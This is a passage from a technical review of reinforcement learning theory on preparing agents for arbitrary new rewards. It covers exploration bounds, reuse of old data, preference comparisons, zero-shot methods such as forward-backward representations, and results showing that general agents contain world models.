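Wu and colleagues tested their gap-based algorithm for 50,000 episodes in a random environment with 10 states, 10 actions and 5 steps. The agent could earn a reward in only one state, and the one action that led there from the start worked 40% of the time, which gave a gap of 0.4. The algorithm's error fell faster than the worst-case rate. But they didn't run a competing algorithm, and they simplified the bonus by setting its constants and logarithms to 1 and leaving out its smallest term. The experiment therefore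 supports the predicted rate of improvement but not the number of episodes in the theorem.

*Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (Russo and Pacchiano, 2025) also reports successful experiments in tabular environments with several rewards at once. The agent estimates the values of given policies under those rewards instead of finding the best policy for each. Its method adapts MR-NaS, an exploration scheme that Russo and Vannella proposed in 2024 for finding the best policy under each of several rewards. The new version uses a lower bound for the particular environment to choose where to explore. Calculating the best exploration policy exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so the agent solves a simpler approximation.

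The largest environment that Kaufmann and colleagues or Wu and colleagues used has only 441 states, whereas a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take about 10³⁰ forms. Neither group varied the number of states to measure its effect on the extra exploration needed. A larger corridor or grid would still not test the full factor of S, because each action would lead only to neighbouring cells, so B would stay at 2 in the corridor and at most 4 in the grid.

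## What do the bounds imply for the cost of an agent that can be given new rewards?

All the bounds so far are on the number of exploration episodes. Each new reward also requires computation to turn it into a policy, and someone has to specify it in a form the agent can use.

### Computing a policy for each reward

In these theorems, the agent that accepts new rewards is a planning procedure run on stored data, not a neural network that takes a goal as input. Jin and colleagues' agent consists of a dataset, a model estimated from it, and a planner that starts from scratch for each reward. The linear algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues likewise returns a procedure that takes a reward and computes a policy from the stored data.

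In a tabular environment, value iteration can plan for a new reward with little computation. For every location, action and step in the thousand-location building, it multiplies 1,000 transition probabilities by the values of the next locations. Each reward therefore requires S²AH = 2 × 10⁸ multiplications, which take a fifth of a second at a billion per second. Natural policy gradient, the other planner that Jin and colleagues analyse, repeats a calculation of this size 4H³ log A/ε² times. At ε = 0.2 that is about 1.8 million repetitions, which would take more than four days at the same speed.

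In linear environments the computation can be much larger, because the agent has no table of probabilities and has to process its data again for every reward. With 100 features and ten actions, it needs at least 1,000 multiplications per recorded transition. The leading term of Wagenmaker and colleagues' bound is 8 × 10¹¹ episodes at H = 20 and ε = 0.2, so a single reward would take about nine days at the same speed. Several processors could share this work, and the robot doesn't have to explore again.

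The planner also needs the complete reward function, which is 200,000 numbers for the building. A one-line rule can generate them if the manager only wants the robot to be in the office. There is no such rule for an objective like moving considerately around people.

### When does preparing for every reward pay off?

The alternative is to retrain the robot from scratch whenever the reward changes. Each run takes 2 × 10⁹ episodes in leading terms, so k rewards take k × 2 × 10⁹. Preparing for every reward takes 2 × 10¹² episodes, however many rewards follow. Steier concludes that the two totals are equal at about k = S, which is 1,000 rewards for the building.

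If the engineer knows the whole list of rewards, the robot can use Chen and Zhang's algorithm to learn them all together, and the total exploration grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

| Number of rewards | Separate runs | Joint learning from a known list | Preparing for every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 9.2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹² |
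| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |

Going by the leading terms alone, joint learning requires less exploration than learning each reward separately once there are two rewards. If we include its eight replays of every policy, that threshold rises to 31 rewards. The remaining constants and logarithms could raise or lower this number.

Keeping the logarithm of 1/δ lowers the break-even point from 1,000 rewards to 218 at δ = 0.01, because preparing for every reward then takes 218 times as much exploration as preparing for one. If the probability that all the separate runs succeed must be 99%, each run has to be more reliable, and the break-even point falls to about 109 rewards.

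The waiting time also matters. At a thousand episodes a second, it is 23 days for one reward and 63 years for every reward. An engineer who changed the reward once a year would take a thousand years to reach the thousandth. Retraining also works for rewards the engineer chooses after watching the robot, because each run collects new data.

Engineers often don't know how many rewards there will be. They can still limit the total number of episodes by retraining for each of the first 1,000 rewards and exploring for every reward only if another one arrives. If there are at most 1,000 rewards, this takes no more episodes than exploring for every reward at the start. If there are more, the total is 4 × 10¹² episodes, twice what it would have been had the engineers known the number of rewards in advance.

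### Keeping the old data

Steier's comparison assumes that each run starts with no data. But the doors work the same way under every reward, so an engineer has no reason to discard data from earlier runs. If the robot needs 2,500 trials of a door and already has 2,400 on record, it only has to collect 100 more.

For linear MDPs, *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) determines how many new episodes an agent needs when it starts with a dataset and can observe the reward. Its algorithm, FTPedel, collects the fewest new episodes that, combined with the old data, make the uncertainty in every policy's value small enough. The uncertainty allowed for each policy scales with the square of its shortfall from the optimal value, or with ε² if that is larger, so the values of clearly bad policies can remain more uncertain. Up to powers of H and lower-order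 terms, no algorithm can guarantee an ε-optimal policy with fewer new episodes.

The reduction in exploration depends on not counting the episodes that produced the old data. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano contrast their result with one from Xie and colleagues, who gave the agent access to the policy behind the old data but counted every episode it ran with that policy. In the worst case, the agent gained nothing from that access. An engineer who changes a reward already has the data from earlier runs, so Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's setting applies.

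Old data can be enough to find a good policy without being enough to confirm that it is good. Suppose the robot's record covers only the way to the office. A pessimistic planner will send it there, and that may well be the best choice under the new reward. But the record doesn't show whether going to the storeroom would give more reward. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that confirming a policy requires broader coverage than finding it, so a robot that must guarantee its result may have to explore places it will never use.

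*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) studies the tabular case. Its algorithm first roughly estimates how often different policies visit each place. It then explores with one policy that imitates the old data and another that seeks out places those data cover badly, and it plans pessimistically from all the data. The amount of new exploration it needs may be only proportional to σ, the share of its steps that the best policy spends in those badly covered places. The agent doesn't need the reward until it starts planning.

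If the best policy for a new reward spends one step in 20 in badly covered places, σ is 0.05. The top-up could then be as small as 10⁸ episodes, or 28 hours at a thousand episodes a second. If every later reward were like this, the break-even point would rise from 1,000 rewards to about 20,000. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the old data is plentiful everywhere else. If a reward is in a wing that the robot has never entered, most of the best route could be uncovered.

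Sometimes it is hard to change the exploration policy while data are coming in. *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (2023) gives a method that uses an existing dataset to fix the exploration policy in advance. With enough new episodes, the size of the existing dataset has to grow only as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for a purely offline method.

### Asking people to compare episodes

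An engineer who can't write down a reward may still be able to watch two episodes and say which is better. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates exploration from collecting these judgements. Earlier algorithms with theoretical guarantees alternated between the two, so people had to wait while the agent explored.

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. The robot first explores without a reward until it has an accurate model of the transitions. It then uses the model to find pairs of policies whose expected features differ in directions that earlier pairs have not tested. If the earlier pairs all differ in speed, for example, the next pair might differ in comfort. The robot runs each policy in a pair once and records the two episodes. People then say which of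 the two they prefer, and the robot fits the weights to their answers and plans for the resulting reward.

None of the exploration depends on what people want, so the same pairs can serve for another objective. The engineer only has to collect new judgements. Leaving out powers of H and the sizes of the features and weights, the robot needs

(S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of episodes and κ²d²/ε² human comparisons.

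The number of comparisons doesn't depend on S or A. In an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, people had to judge all the pairs. With three features in the building and a total reward of at most 1, S²Ad is 3 × 10⁷ and κ²d² is about 233, so separating the two steps reduces the number of pairs people must judge by a factor of about 130,000.

The quantity κ measures how little a comparison reveals. In the standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model, people prefer the better of two episodes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in total reward. If the difference is large, they nearly always choose the same episode, and their answers reveal almost nothing about how much better it is. For total rewards of up to r, this gives

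κ = 2 + e^r + e^(−r).

(The printed definition has 2r in the exponents, but the derivation gives r.) κ is about 5 when r = 1 and about 490 million when r = 20, the largest total in the building.

Zhan and colleagues reduce this problem by asking people to compare two actions in the same situation, assuming that the robot acts optimally afterwards. κ then depends on the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If no action loses more than 2 units, κ is below 10. But people have to judge what the best possible behaviour would achieve after each action, which may be harder than comparing two recorded episodes.

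Even in the favourable case, with three features, a total reward of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2.3 million comparisons for each new objective. The full theorem multiplies this by H⁵ and other factors. Like the exploration bounds, the formula shows how the number scales but is a poor forecast of it. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also choose informative comparisons in batches, which lets several people answer at once. In their experiments, the agent needed only a small number of comparisons to be competitive with agents that received numerical rewards.

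### Is it a handicap to accept new rewards?

Suppose one developer builds a robot that will only ever serve one objective, and another builds a robot for the same building that must accept any objective. In the worst case the second robot needs a thousand times as much exploration, which seems to put its developer at a serious competitive disadvantage. Jin and colleagues treat the factor of S as the extra exploration needed for good coverage, and Steier calls it "the price of reward generality". Neither discusses competition between developers, so the disadvantage is an inference from their results.

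The most direct reply is that nobody needs every reward. Chen and Zhang argue that a strategy that ignores the list of rewards may collect substantially more data than the list requires. For 1,000 known rewards in the building, the factor is about 7 in leading terms. This helps a developer whose customers choose from a menu, but it is less useful to one who wants to correct the robot's objective after noticing an unexpected problem, because that correction is probably not on the list.

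Wagenmaker and colleagues give another reply for linear environments. They conclude that using a known reward to direct exploration has no advantage in the worst case, up to powers of H. A third reply follows from the proofs of Kaufmann and colleagues, although they don't present it as one. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, the factor is at most about the number of outcomes per action.

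All three replies rely on worst-case comparisons. In a particular building, a robot with a single objective, such as the one that earns its reward by staying in the lobby, can need far less than 1/S of the exploration required to prepare for every reward. The extra exploration could therefore be greater than the theorems suggest, even in a linear environment or one with few outcomes per action.

Top-up exploration seems the better answer to the competitive worry. The second developer can train for one objective, start work at the same time as the first, and explore further when the objective changes. Accepting new rewards then requires no extra exploration until there is a new reward. The full factor of S applies only if the robot must switch to an arbitrary objective without exploring further. Immediate switching could matter if exploring in the real environment is dangerous, or if pursuing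 the old objective does harm while the robot is still learning about the new one.

### Networks that accept a reward as input

An engineer may want a trained network that acts on a new reward immediately, without a planner. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it to exclude planning and fine-tuning once the reward arrives.

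One method uses successor features and assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and comfort. A policy's successor features are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect to collect from now on by following that policy. If one route gives 12 units of speed and 3 of comfort, it is worth 12 to a passenger who cares only about speed and 7.5 to one who gives each a weight of one half. Given new weights, the agent can evaluate its stored policies this way and choose the action with the highest estimated value under any of those policies.

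Forward-backward representations don't need features chosen in advance. The network predicts how often the agent will visit each state s⁺ after taking action a in state s, usually giving less weight to later visits. It stores the prediction as a product of two lists of d numbers:

expected visits to s⁺ = F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺).

When a reward arrives, the agent computes z = Σ B(s⁺) r(s⁺) and then always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. For one policy in the building, a full table of expected visits has 10 million entries, while the lists for F and B contain 1.1 million numbers in total when d = 100.

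*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward, whereas successor features are limited to the features they start with. But a small d requires the table of visits to be close to low rank, meaning it is nearly a combination of a few patterns. Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, show that the table is not close to low rank but becomes so if one leaves out the first few steps. Intuitively, the robot's position one step from now depends on exactly which room it is in, while after many steps the starting room matters less. They also prove how accurately one can estimate this shifted table from a finite sample of its entries.

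That result still falls short of the guarantees for tabular and linear MDPs, because it assumes samples of the table itself, whereas an agent has to collect episodes, train a network on them and then act. As of October 2026, no bound seems to have appeared on the number of episodes a forward-backward agent needs to become ε-optimal for every reward.

*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a partial result. For rewards that are linear in the features, it bounds the agent's shortfall in terms of the error in its successor features, but it doesn't show how much data would make that error small. The required accuracy can be high because small losses at each step add up. If the predicted total reward after each action is off by at most e, choosing the action with the best prediction can lose up to 2e per step.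 Over 20 steps, e must be at most 0.005 to guarantee a total loss of at most ε = 0.2.

Coverage also matters for networks. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a network trained on a fixed dataset can make errors when it extrapolates to actions outside the data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) trains several versions of F and sends the agent where their outputs differ, much as RF-UCRL goes where its error bound is largest. In its experiments, the agent needed significantly less data than with other exploration methods, but this result comes without a worst-case guarantee.

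A short list of likely rewards can also help a network. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), if the developer knows how likely each task is, there is no reason to expect forward-backward features to be optimal, and training should target those tasks. The paper also notes that the zero-shot framework assumes the agent knows the reward completely when it starts to act. The framework therefore gives an agent that is unsure what its user wants no incentive to find out more.

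### Rewards and environments outside the guarantee

In the tabular theorems, "every reward" means every function of the state, the action and the step. If the robot's record doesn't show whether a person was asleep in the room, no amount of exploration prepares it for a reward that depends on not waking people. Some objectives, such as visiting all rooms equally often, are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy for such an objective acts at random, and the standard forward-backward method may fail to find it whatever reward is chosen.

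The environment may also change after exploration. Suppose that at every step, the new probabilities of the next state differ from the old ones by a total variation distance of 0.001. The bound that Kaufmann and colleagues proved for mistaken distributions also applies to this change. In a 20-step episode, the reward still available after each step sums to 190, so a policy's value can change by up to 0.001 × 190 = 0.19. A policy that was optimal before the change can therefore be up to 0.38 below the new optimum. That is almost twice the permitted shortfall of 0.2, which the robot needed trillions of episodes to meet.

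In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski and Jonsson (2026) extend successor features to linear MDPs in which both the reward and the transitions can differ between tasks. Their bound grows with the mismatch between the tasks' transitions and reduces to the usual guarantee when the transitions are the same. They tested the method only in grid environments.

### What an agent with many goals must have learned

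A network has no explicit table of transition probabilities, so it might seem able to avoid the work of learning one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that it can't do so if it is good at a wide enough range of long goals. Their goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, with alternatives allowed. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least 1 − f times the best possible. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

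√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) ).

Suppose the robot must choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts at the front door. The door must open either at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot picks the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. If it switches at about k = 90, we can infer that the door opens about nine times in ten. With n = 101 and f = 0.1, the formula limits the error for this door to about 0.045.

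Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error in the extracted probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the length of the longest goals that the agents handled well on average.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed transitions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. An agent needs to know less to pursue new goals than to handle new environments. If a lamp and a door in a building always change together, a robot can pursue any goal there without knowing which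 one controls the other, but it needs to know this if someone removes the lamp.

Jin and colleagues also recovered transition probabilities from an agent's choices to prove that the factor of S is unavoidable. They used the choices to show how much information the agent's data must have contained, and so how many episodes it needed. Richens and colleagues show what a finished policy contains, however the agent was trained. They don't say how many episodes training takes, but they infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

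The choices differ too. In Jin and colleagues' construction only one choice of lift matters, whereas Richens and colleagues prove that agents with only one-step goals need no model. The two results are compatible. On its own, a choice between two lifts shows which is better but not where either goes, and it shows nothing if the lifts are identical. Jin and colleagues can infer more from the choice because each lift in their building must follow one of a known collection of patterns.

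The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't imply the factor of S either, because it limits the error in each probability separately. Suppose a lift goes to 1,000 floors with equal probability, so it reaches each floor one time in 1,000. With n = 101 and f = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 0.0047 per floor, nearly five times the probability. A robot could be good at all goals of this length and still be badly wrong about the chance of reaching a particular set of floors. The formula keeps the total error over all floors below 0.1 only if the robot is good at goals with more than 220,000 subgoals.
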